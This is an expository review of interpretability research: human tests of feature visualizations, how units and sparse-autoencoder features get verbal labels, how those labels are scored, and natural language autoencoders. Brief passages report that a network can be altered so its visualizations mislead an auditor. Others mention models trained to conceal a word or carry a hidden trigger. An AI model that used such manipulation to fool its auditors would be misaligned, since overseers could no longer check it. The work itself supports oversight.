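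Text examples seem to work better than images. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people looked for an intruder among passages that activated a feature of a language model. Across 56 features, their average accuracy was 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and it rose to 78% for passages from the top of the activation range. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but stayed well above chance. The task differs too much from the image tests for a direct comparison. Its examples also came from lower in the range, whereas the reference images in the harder vision tests were always extreme. Some of the difference may therefore come from showing people examples that match the strength being tested.

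Testing a whole dictionary on people is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data so that others could develop automatic measures. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) made an early attempt at automation, using a program that scores how similar two images look. The program predicted people's choices moderately well for early layers of ResNet-50, scoring at most 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The intruder task looks easier to automate, because language models' scores on individual features correlated with people's at 0.85.

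### Pointing and describing

People can also do well on the two-image choice test by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed this by replacing the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's range. These carry almost no information about the unit, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could still see the weakly activating images, and if these showed corn, for example, a new photograph of corn was probably the wrong choice.

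Raw scores are a poor basis for comparing networks, since the benefit of elimination differs between them. In the 2023 results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and this transformer 80%, but the order reverses when each is measured from its own baseline. Elimination doesn't explain why photographs beat generated pictures, because Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they showed a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

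People can also be tested without a wrong answer on the screen. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) describes a task in which people predict where in a new image a feature will activate. In the fuller study by Colin and colleagues, participants saw a MACO picture and nine strongly activating photographs, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active. They then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which the researchers used to avoid polysemantic units.

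The score for a click depends on how the heat at that point compares with the rest of the photograph. The coldest point scores 0, a point with average heat scores 0.5 and the hottest scores 1. Suppose 70% of the pixels are colder than average. A pixel hotter than 91% of the others is 21 percentage points above that 70% mark, out of a possible 30, so a click on it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 21/30 = 0.85. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but this is a little high, since random clicks in this example would score only 0.4 on average.

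A second task asked participants to describe a feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people across the two tasks. The table gives click scores out of 100.

| Network | What it learned from | Clicks | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
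|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, meaning general-purpose networks that others adapt to specific tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, a network of similar size, on both measures. Again, a network's performance on other vision tasks didn't predict how readable it was.

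Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest scores for both clicks and agreement. Readers' confidence that they understand a feature is therefore weak evidence that they do. This is a particular concern for semantic dictionaries, which give readers no feedback on their guesses.

Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.91 for clicks, but it was based on only six networks. In a similar analysis in 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people could predict the unit. Both results can be true, since the first compares network averages and the second compares individual units. Concentrated features may also help people more in a clicking task than in a choice between whole photographs.

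A weakness of the clicking task is that its heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active. Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks using a different heatmap method and got broadly the same ranking of networks, so their main conclusion probably doesn't depend on the choice of method.

Two smaller studies used ratings and descriptions to compare ways of generating pictures. In the larger one, Görgün and colleagues showed 58 people pictures from VITAL and other methods. Participants rated VITAL's pictures of hidden units as better matches for the image patches that most activated those units. This test favors VITAL, which generates its pictures from the statistics of such patches. A more telling result is that people who saw a generated picture with no hint of what it represented came closer to the correct name with VITAL. However, all the pictures in that part of the study were of output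 classes rather than hidden units.

Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models rate pictures for 100 features of a sparse autoencoder, without telling them which method had produced each picture. Both the people and the models found the pictures from the researchers' own diffusion-based method clearer than MACO's. Clear pictures can still be inaccurate, since the raters could all see the same obvious object in a set of images and be wrong about what activates the feature.

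### Whether generated pictures reflect ordinary behaviour

All these experiments test how well people read the pictures, without testing the pictures themselves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined whether a feature visualization reflects how a unit responds to natural images, and found that it can fail to. Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations change completely while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, shouldn't rely on feature visualizations to check a network that someone else has trained.

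Most networks have not been tampered with, so the researchers also examined an ordinary GoogLeNet. They chose its output units because they knew what each one should respond to. If a generated picture for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same hidden units as photographs of cats do. In about the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from the generated picture differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations from photographs of other things did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

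Some difference would be harmless in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges. It is more of a concern in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The check covered only output units and pictures made with the 2017 method, so pictures for hidden units or from newer methods might do better.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a smaller error than always predicting the midpoint of the unit's range. If the activation can range from 0 to 100, predicting 50 for every image will never be wrong by more than 50. Knowing the extremes can't improve on that guarantee because many different functions have the same highest and lowest points but differ everywhere else.

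This theorem covers the worst case, and actual units may be much better behaved. The 82% accuracy in the first two-image experiment shows that generated pictures contain useful information about how units respond to photographs, but that experiment used only photographs from the ends of each unit's range. With less extreme photographs, results were near chance, as one would expect if a unit's peak reveals little about the rest of its behaviour.

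Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. They advise researchers to look at exemplars alongside the generated pictures. Whenever someone proposes a new method, they also recommend comparing activations layer by layer, as they did. They add that exemplars are not a complete safeguard, because others have shown that those can be manipulated too.

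## Verbal labels: how they are produced and how well they fit

A label spares the reader the work that participants did in these experiments, because another person or a program has already described what the examples share. Most labels are made this way, so a label is usually a summary of a dictionary entry. It takes up much less screen space than nine photographs, and people can search for it. But faults in the examples can make the label misleading. If the passages that most activate a feature are all about Redbubble, the obvious label is "Redbubble", regardless of what activates the feature less strongly.

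### From annotated photographs to language models

The earliest of these methods chose labels from a fixed list. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, relies on photographs in which people have marked and named objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit, a program finds the areas where the unit is most active and compares them with the marked areas for every concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the unit's areas contain 60 pixels, the marked dogs contain 100 and they share 40, then "dog" scores 40/120, or about 0.33. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score, even if the right concept is missing from the list.

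MILAN, by Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2022), describes units in free text. The researchers asked people to describe the image regions that most activated various units, then trained a captioning model on those descriptions. The method favours captions that fit a unit's regions better than they fit images in general, which makes vague labels like "objects" less likely.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model read passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and write a short summary of what activates it. They also introduced a way to score the summary. A language model uses it to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measures how well the predictions match the actual activations. Bricken and colleagues applied the approach to sparse autoencoder features in the same year, and other researchers have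 since used it on millions of such features.

These labels are often poor. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B and their Neuronpedia labels. For 155 of the features, the top examples had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels and 22 had inaccurate ones. So only 11.5% of the sample had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label.

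Most of the problems in this sample arose before the language model wrote any labels. A model that has to label a dozen unrelated passages will still produce a label, and the reader can't tell from its wording that the passages are unrelated. However, the figure comes from a single dictionary and depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as coherent, and they may have missed some patterns.

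### Agents that run experiments

Examples often fit several labels equally well. If a unit's top photographs all show red apples, the unit might respond to redness, to roundness or to apples. A program can test these possibilities by making an image of a green apple or a red cube and measuring the unit's activation. MAIA, by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), is a language-model agent that uses tools to design and run such experiments before settling on a description. SAGE, by Jiaojiao Han and colleagues (2026), proposes, tests and refines labels for the features of language models in a similar way.

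Agents also make it practical to hold labels to stricter standards. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires a label to account for most of a feature's activations and to withstand deliberate attempts to disprove it, including with edge cases and weaker activations. It also limits the label to one or two short sentences. These requirements conflict when a feature responds to several unrelated things, since an accurate label may then have to be long.

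MAIA's main drawback is cost. For *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues paid about $180 to have it label 200 neurons. At that rate, labelling a dictionary of 8,192 features would cost more than $7,000. MAIA also returned no description for about 30 of the 200 neurons on the first attempt.

Labeling takes much less work if the features that matter are chosen first. In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build small image classifiers that use only a few features from a large dictionary. For a task with ten classes of photographs, their method kept about 34 of 8,192 features, few enough for an agent to name individually. They still recommend that a person check the names. Even an accurate name doesn't show that the classifier uses the feature for a good reason, since the feature may track something that often appears alongside the right answer but doesn't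 determine it.

### Wording a feature from its vector

Meng and colleagues' own method doesn't need examples when it labels a feature. It starts from the feature's *decoder direction*, the vector that the sparse autoencoder adds to its reconstruction of the model's activations when the feature is active. A language model then turns this vector into words:

1. The model receives a fixed prompt, which ends with the words "The target concept is:".
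2. At one layer, the program adds the feature's direction to the activations at the last four tokens of the prompt. It first scales the direction to a fifth of the average length of the activation vectors there.
3. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens.

In symbols, the second step replaces each activation vector h with

h′ = h + 0.2 · n · v/‖v‖

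where v is the feature's direction and n is the average length of the vectors h. Nothing else in the input differs between features. (Natural language autoencoders, a related method, put whole activation vectors into words.)

An ordinary language model does this task very badly, agreeing with Neuronpedia's labels for less than 3% of features. Meng and colleagues therefore trained the later layers on up to 48,000 pairs of features and labels. They tested the best version on features it had not seen in training. It agreed with the existing label for 52% and 56% of features in two test sets drawn from the whole dictionary, and for 81% of features near the start of the dictionary, where good labels are more common.

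This approach still depends on top examples, because the training labels are summaries of them. If those labels have a systematic fault, the model may learn it. The researchers removed pairs with incoherent examples or vague labels from both the training and the test data, so the results provide little evidence about the kind of feature that made up most of their sample of 200.

The measure of agreement is also lenient. A second language model compares the two labels and counts them as agreeing if one is a special case of the other, as "dog" is of "animal", or if they are directly associated.

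Some of the new labels look better than the old ones. One feature has the Neuronpedia label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but it consistently activates most strongly on the word "forever", which is the label the trained model produced. The researchers selected these cases and don't report how common they are. Speed is a more certain advantage, because the model can label features from a new dictionary for the same layer without anyone searching a large body of text. On one such dictionary, agreement ranged from 57% to 66%.

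### Why top examples are too easy a test

The obvious test of a label is whether it fits the inputs that activate the unit most. This measures only *recall*, the share of strongly activating inputs that the label covers. It does not measure *precision*, the share of the inputs covered by the label that activate the unit.

Here is an invented unit that responds to hanging flaps, and most strongly to the ears of dogs. The dataset has ten photographs.

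| Photograph | Activation | "Animal" | "Dog" | "Hanging flap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beagle | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Basset hound | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leather glove on a hook | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| Drooping leaf | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Cat, horse, sparrow, goldfish, lizard | 0 each | Yes | No | No |

All three labels fit the top three photographs, so each has a recall of 100%. But "animal" also fits five photographs that don't activate the unit at all, so its precision is 3/8, or 38%.

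A stricter test is the correlation between the activation a and the presence of the concept c, which is 1 if the label fits and 0 if it doesn't:

ρ = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(cᵢ − c̄)²)

Here ā and c̄ are averages over all the inputs. The correlation is positive if the average activation is higher when the concept is present. For "animal", the average activation is 3 when the label fits and 3.5 when it doesn't, so the correlation is slightly negative, at −0.06. It is 0.92 for "dog" and 0.88 for "hanging flap". The label "animal" is almost useless for predicting the unit's activation, although it passed the test on top examples perfectly.

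*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 evaluation methods into one mathematical framework and proposes two checks for their scores. One check removes some of the marks showing where a concept is present, and the other adds false marks. A good score should drop in both cases. Scoring labels only on highly activating inputs fails these checks. Scoring them on a mixture of top and random inputs also fails, probably because a small random sample contains few of the inputs that an overly broad label wrongly covers.

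Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect. Inputs that activate the neuron less strongly are often very different from the top ones and can't be reliably predicted from them. These findings strengthen the worry that weak activations, though individually minor, add up. A label written from the top examples may therefore leave out most of the neuron's influence.

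### Testing labels across the whole range

Until recently, measuring these correlations with human judgements was too expensive. Labelling 50,000 photographs for one neuron and one description costs about $600, and a few thousand neurons could cost close to $1 million. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues found a way to measure the correlations for $2.16 per description.

They chose 100 random neurons near the end of each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and labelled each neuron with five methods, which gave 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels. Crowd workers saw a label with 15 photographs at a time and selected the photographs that showed the concept, without seeing the neuron's activations. For each pair, three workers judged each of 180 photographs, making 540,000 judgements in total.

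Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of 180 photographs may not include a single mountain goat. The researchers therefore used *importance sampling*, which selects informative inputs more often and then gives them less weight to compensate. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, first estimates which photographs show the concept. A photograph is then more likely to be selected if it will probably contribute a lot to the correlation, for example because it seems to show a goat and strongly activates the neuron. One draw in five is made at random, without these estimates. In the final calculation, a photograph that had 50 times the normal chance of selection counts only a fiftieth as much. On average, this gives the same result as a random sample, but it needs only about one-thirteenth as many photographs for the same accuracy.

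Crowd workers also make mistakes, at a rate that the researchers put at about 23%. Errors of this size can overwhelm a rare concept. If one photograph in 100 shows a goat, a worker with this error rate will select about 23 of the other 99. The researchers therefore calculate how probable it is that the concept is present, given all three answers. Suppose the probability is 5% before anyone has looked. If all three workers select the photograph, the probability rises to

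0.05 × 0.77³ / (0.05 × 0.77³ + 0.95 × 0.23³) ≈ 0.66

If only two of them select the concept, the probability that it is present is 0.15, although a majority vote would have counted it as present. The main analysis replaces the flat 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph.

The table gives the average correlation over both networks. The third column includes SigLIP's estimates, and the fourth starts from 5% for every photograph.

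| Method | Where the label comes from | With SigLIP | Without SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | The concept that best predicts activations across the whole range | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The phrase in a list that best matches the most activating images, according to the model CLIP | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | The annotated concept whose images tend to have the highest activations | 0.132 | 0.081 |
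| MAIA | An agent's experiments | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model's summary of captions for the most activating images | 0.104 | 0.085 |

Even at the best average correlation, 0.21, knowing whether the concept is present accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

The two methods that rely on large language models did worse than CLIP-Dissect, a much simpler method that took about five minutes to label a whole layer of ResNet-50. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' focus on highly activating inputs, which makes the labels too specific, and to the uneven quality of their descriptions. MAIA sometimes gave the best description, as with "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one neuron, but at other times it missed the right concept. The researchers think Linear Explanations came first because it was the only method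 designed to fit the whole range of activations.

This explanation is plausible, and the results on lower activations support it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the methods also differ in the concepts they can choose from and the models they use. The version of Linear Explanations in the study used SigLIP to find its labels, so an analysis that includes SigLIP's estimates may favour it. Without those estimates, it still came first on average, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant for either network. Its lead over the other three methods remained significant for both.

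### Weighted lists and the limits of a phrase

A single phrase has a further disadvantage in a test of correlation: it either fits an input or doesn't, while activations vary in strength. Oikarinen and Weng's proposal was to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For the invented unit above, such a description could be

4.5 × "dog" + 3.5 × "hanging flap"

This predicts an activation of 8 for each of the three dogs, 3.5 for the glove and the leaf, and 0 for everything else. The correlation with the actual activations is 0.99, higher than for either concept alone.

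Weighted lists also did better on real neurons. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues scored the explanations automatically, using SigLIP instead of the crowd workers. Linear Explanations with one concept had an average correlation of 0.241 for ResNet-50 and 0.297 for ViT-B-16. With weighted lists, the averages rose to 0.377 and 0.349. The lists averaged 4.7 concepts for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for ViT-B-16.

Adding concepts to a description can raise or lower its score. INVERT can join up to three concepts with logical operators such as "and" and "or", which raised its score from 0.187 to 0.234 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.110 for ViT-B-16. The researchers didn't test any of the longer descriptions on people, because workers would have had to judge every concept separately. So it is unclear how much a reader gains from a list of five weighted concepts, which is harder to take in than a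 phrase.

Some of the remaining error comes from the raters, who often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.27 for ResNet-50's labels and 0.19 for the transformer's. But even the automatic scores, which don't depend on the raters, averaged below 0.4.

The neurons themselves are probably another cause. One ResNet-50 neuron in the study responds to both trains and invertebrates, and no short phrase could describe it well. By contrast, a neuron in the transformer seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, and its label had a correlation above 0.5. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that scores for one-sentence labels make it hard to separate the quality of the label from the interpretability of what it describes. A low score may mean that the labelling method failed or that no simple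 description exists.

Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features, because each feature is more likely to have a single meaning that its top examples show. That may be true for the clearest features. But in Meng and colleagues' sample, more than three quarters of the features had top examples with no coherent pattern, so there was little for a better labelling method to describe.

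## The argument that words lose nuance

Verbal labels may fit units badly because the labels are poor, or because words are the wrong medium. The argument in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is that words are the wrong medium. The article calls reducing a unit to words "a lossy operation", a term from data compression, where a lossy method discards details that nobody can recover afterwards. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

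1. Several units can share one name but respond to slightly different things, as with GoogLeNet's floppy-ear units.
2. Some familiar sights have no good name, such as sunlight on rippling water.
3. Some of a network's abstractions may be too foreign for words.
4. In all these cases, a canonical example preserves what words leave out.

The article leaves the last premise implicit, but without it the conclusion that examples represent units better than words doesn't follow.

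The article offers little evidence for any of this. It claims only that the floppy-ear units "appear" to differ. The light on the water is an odd example, because most readers can picture it from the article's own phrase, and oceanographers call it sun glitter. The example shows that everyday vocabulary has gaps, which is a weaker point.

The idea of foreign abstractions was speculative in 2018, but chess research now provides some evidence for it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and kept those that seemed absent from human games. The researchers had no shared language for these concepts, so they illustrated them with puzzles. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the puzzles, and all four performed better afterwards. Examples can therefore convey a concept that has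 no name, at least to experts. The study doesn't show that a verbal explanation would have done worse.

### Three meanings of "lossy"

The claim that words lose nuance could apply to the short labels in current use, to any description people would have time to read, or to language itself, however long the text. The floppy-ear example supports only the claim about short labels, because saying that the ears differ in droopiness, length and surroundings already begins to describe the differences in words. The article's remark that language would fail "entirely" for foreign abstractions is a much stronger claim about language itself.

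In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing words don't match the concepts that networks learn, but they accept that a description may exist for any concept, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. They propose coining new words. Without the word "house", people would have to repeat a description every time, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". A new word also discourages people from assuming that a unit matches a familiar idea. For a neuron that seems to track sentiment, they suggest a separate term for the machine's version of sentiment, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human one. People would still have to learn what the new word means, and examples are an obvious way to teach them.

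If the question is only how much information text can hold, language has no relevant limit. A text of n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens can distinguish at most Vⁿ cases, so its capacity is

n · log₂ V bits

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses this formula to compare text with vectors. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token can carry up to 15.6 bits. A direction in mixed4d has 528 coordinates. If we round each to one of 256 values, the direction takes 528 × 8 = 4,224 bits, which would fit into 271 tokens. But the text would be a meaningless string. A claim about the limits of language therefore has to be about what people can understand from a text, which is much harder to measure than how many bits it can hold.

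### Many features, one label

For short labels, part of the loss is easy to calculate. If three units share the label "floppy ear" and are equally common, a reader who sees the label still lacks log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about which unit it refers to. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a dictionary of N entries in which label ℓ covers n(ℓ) of them, the average loss is

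Σ (n(ℓ)/N) · log₂ n(ℓ)

where the sum runs over the different labels.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, applied this formula to 722 sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Experts had labelled the features by hand, using only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with another. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.5 bits. The labels lost 2.85 of these on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between seven equally likely features.

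Some of this loss is harmless, because a dictionary entry also comes with the name of its layer. The "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 layers, and 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in more than one layer. The other 46 repeat within a single layer, so the layer's name doesn't help distinguish their features. The formula also understates the problem by treating "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as entirely different labels, although few readers would know the difference.

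The experts could put some of the missing distinctions into words. In separate notes, they wrote that particular "plural nouns" features were active in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages. The labels omitted these details because they were short (73% had three words or fewer).

Losing a unit's identity is also different from losing nuance, since numbering the units "floppy ear 1", "floppy ear 2" and "floppy ear 3" would recover all 1.6 bits without explaining anything. McCann proposes a better test but has not run it. A judge would get one feature's label and two texts, one that activates only that feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and would choose the text that matches the label. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge would choose correctly only about half the time.

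Running the same test with pictures would directly check the 2018 argument, since it would show whether people can tell floppy-ear units apart by their canonical examples. The experiments on GoogLeNet mostly used photographs from opposite ends of a single unit's range, so they don't show this.

Examples can also lead to better verbal descriptions. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked at the features that are active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim about the mouth. One feature had a human label about physical or body-related verbs and an automatic label about actions that involve force or effort. Neither label fits the sentence very well. The feature's top examples included "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod concluded that it responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument. The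 examples showed what was wrong with the labels, but the corrected description is also a short phrase.

### Describing neurons in a paragraph

The most thorough test of longer descriptions comes from neuroscience. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, studied neurons in two visual areas of the macaque brain. V1 is an early stage of visual processing, where neurons respond to things like edges at particular angles. V4 is a later stage, where they respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The procedure had five steps:

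1. The researchers used a "digital twin", an artificial network trained on recordings from the monkeys, to predict how each neuron would respond to 1.2 million photographs.
2. For each neuron, they took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses. If the neuron was active enough at rest for a drop to be meaningful, they also took the 15 with the lowest.
3. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, wrote a detailed caption for each photograph. It then summarised the captions in a short description of what excites the neuron and, where possible, another of what suppresses it.
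4. An image generator, Imagen 4.0, made new images from these descriptions.
5. A program moved, rotated and rescaled the new images to find the versions with the most extreme predicted responses.

A description of what excites a neuron counted as successful if the best image ranked above the 95th percentile of the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs, and a description of what suppresses it counted if the best image fell below the 5th. For comparison, the researchers also applied the last step to randomly chosen photographs.

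| Area and target | Images from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, strong response | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, strong response | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% |

At the stricter 99th percentile, 84% of V4 neurons and 81% of V1 neurons still passed the excitation test. For most of these neurons, a short description is enough to produce an image that strongly activates them.

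The results are relevant to artificial networks. All the responses to the new images are the digital twin's predictions, because the researchers didn't show those images to a monkey. For V4, the twin computes each prediction from a weighted sum of activations in a ResNet-50, so the experiment in effect tested descriptions of directions in an image classifier. But these directions may be unusually clear, because Lad and colleagues kept only the neurons that the twin predicted well, which were 52% of the recorded neurons in V4 and 84% in V1.

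The procedure is a lenient test of nuance. If two neurons both respond to eyes but prefer slightly different ones, the same image may activate both strongly, and a single description would pass for both. The fifth step can also compensate for errors in the description. V1 neurons differ largely in the edge angle they prefer, but a description with the wrong angle can still succeed if the program rotates the image. The comparison with random photographs doesn't remove this advantage, because rotation helps much more when the image already contains a suitable edge.

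Lad and colleagues can't tell why suppression in V1 was so much harder to describe. Many different kinds of image may suppress the same neuron, in which case one description would cover only a few of them. The captions may rarely give exact angles and stripe widths, the image generator may not reproduce them accurately, or language may be too coarse for such details.

The coarseness of language seems the least convincing of these explanations as a limit in principle. Neuroscientists describe V1 neurons well with Gabor functions, which are formulas for a striped patch with a certain angle and stripe width. A sentence with a few numbers could express the same thing. The failure may therefore come from the kind of language current models write and read.

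### Whether images can restore what text has lost

Lad and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions preserve the relationships between neurons, which is closer to the floppy-ear problem. Two neurons should have similar descriptions only if they respond alike, and the descriptions should differ otherwise. They measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in several ways and compared the results. The 205 neurons in V4 form 20,910 pairs.

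The next table shows how well each kind of similarity correlates with the similarity of the neurons' activity. The researchers used the vision model DINOv3 to compare images and a small language model to compare texts.

| What stands for each neuron | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| The photographs that activate it most | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Detailed captions of those photographs | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| The short description | 0.36 | 0.23 |
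| Images generated from the description | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Predicted neural responses to the generated images | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The correlations fall when words replace photographs, as expected from the 2018 argument, but rise again when the image generator turns the descriptions back into images. Lad and colleagues interpret the rise as a recovery of what was lost in the text, and conclude that describing the neurons in words loses some information but preserves their meaning.

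"Recovery" is a misleading word for this. An image generator that receives only a description has no other information about the neuron, so anything its images reveal about that neuron must already have been in the text. In information theory, this is called the data processing inequality:

I(neuron; image) ≤ I(neuron; text)

Here I is the amount of information that one thing provides about another. The generator does contribute general knowledge of what things look like, but that knowledge is the same for every neuron. (Moving and rotating the images is different, because the program uses the digital twin's predictions to choose the best version. This can add information about the neuron.)

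A change in how similarity is measured better explains the rise. Suppose one description mentions a shiny black button and another a dark eye with a bright highlight. A program that compares texts may rate them as very different because one is about clothes and the other about anatomy, even though images of the two would look alike. The resemblance was already in the descriptions, but the text comparison didn't measure it.

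Some of the apparent loss therefore comes from the method of comparing texts. Comparing the original photographs with the generated images gives a fairer estimate, because DINOv3 measures both. The correlation then falls from 0.52 to 0.43 in V4 and from 0.62 to 0.34 in V1. These drops include the image generator's mistakes, so they don't measure the loss from words alone. But they suggest that the descriptions leave out much more in V1, where exact angles and widths matter most.

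### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders are a harder test of text, because a model has to reconstruct the activations from the words alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built them for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Each autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activation vector from a single token and writes a text of fewer than 500 tokens about it. The *reconstructor* reads only this text and computes a vector from it. Training adjusts both models to bring the new vector closer to the original.

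The copies can't do this at first, so the researchers begin by training them on summaries of the source texts written by another Claude model. They then score the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance between original and reconstruction) / (average squared distance between original and mean)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the reconstructions lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the activations, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for the Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their texts captured 60 to 80% of the variation between activations.

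This is impressive, but it concerns whole activations rather than units. In a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit, a text from the autoencoder covers one row, which is everything active on one token, while a label covers one column, which is everything that activates one unit. It may be possible to recover a row from a text that doesn't describe what any particular unit responds to. In a semantic dictionary, the closest equivalent to such a text is the readout for one position in a photograph.

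Meng and colleagues' method, which describes a feature in words from its vector, is closer to labelling. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, take another step towards describing directions by using the difference between two activations as the input. When they subtracted the original model's activations from those of models that others had trained to conceal a word, the text revealed the word for most of these models. They also tried analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The texts mostly named the target, here "queen", and rarely mentioned the subtracted word, as one would hope.

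The 20 to 40% of variance that the Claude autoencoders fail to capture doesn't prove that language has a limit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half. The texts also have a maximum length, and a training penalty keeps them close to their original style. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives three reasons, none of them a limit of language, why useful information may be missing from a text: the activation may not contain it, it may not help with the reconstruction, or the verbalizer may not have learned to express it yet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do raise the possibility that some information can't be verbalized, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into a model, but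 they call this concern speculative.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the text is a good description either. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for the open model Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the source text. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose texts contained on average 11 consecutive tokens copied from the source. Copying works because the reconstructor is a language model, so it tends to arrive at a similar activation when it reads the same words as the original model.

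A copied passage is an exemplar rather than a description. This makes the contrast between words and examples less clear for language models than for image classifiers, since the examples are themselves made of words. But the autoencoders must do more than copy, because Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written, more accurately from the verbalizer's texts than from the original documents.

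### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as evidence that a text is true. In their example, a text lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and interprets the state as the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right vector. In that case, deleting the interpretation would not change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

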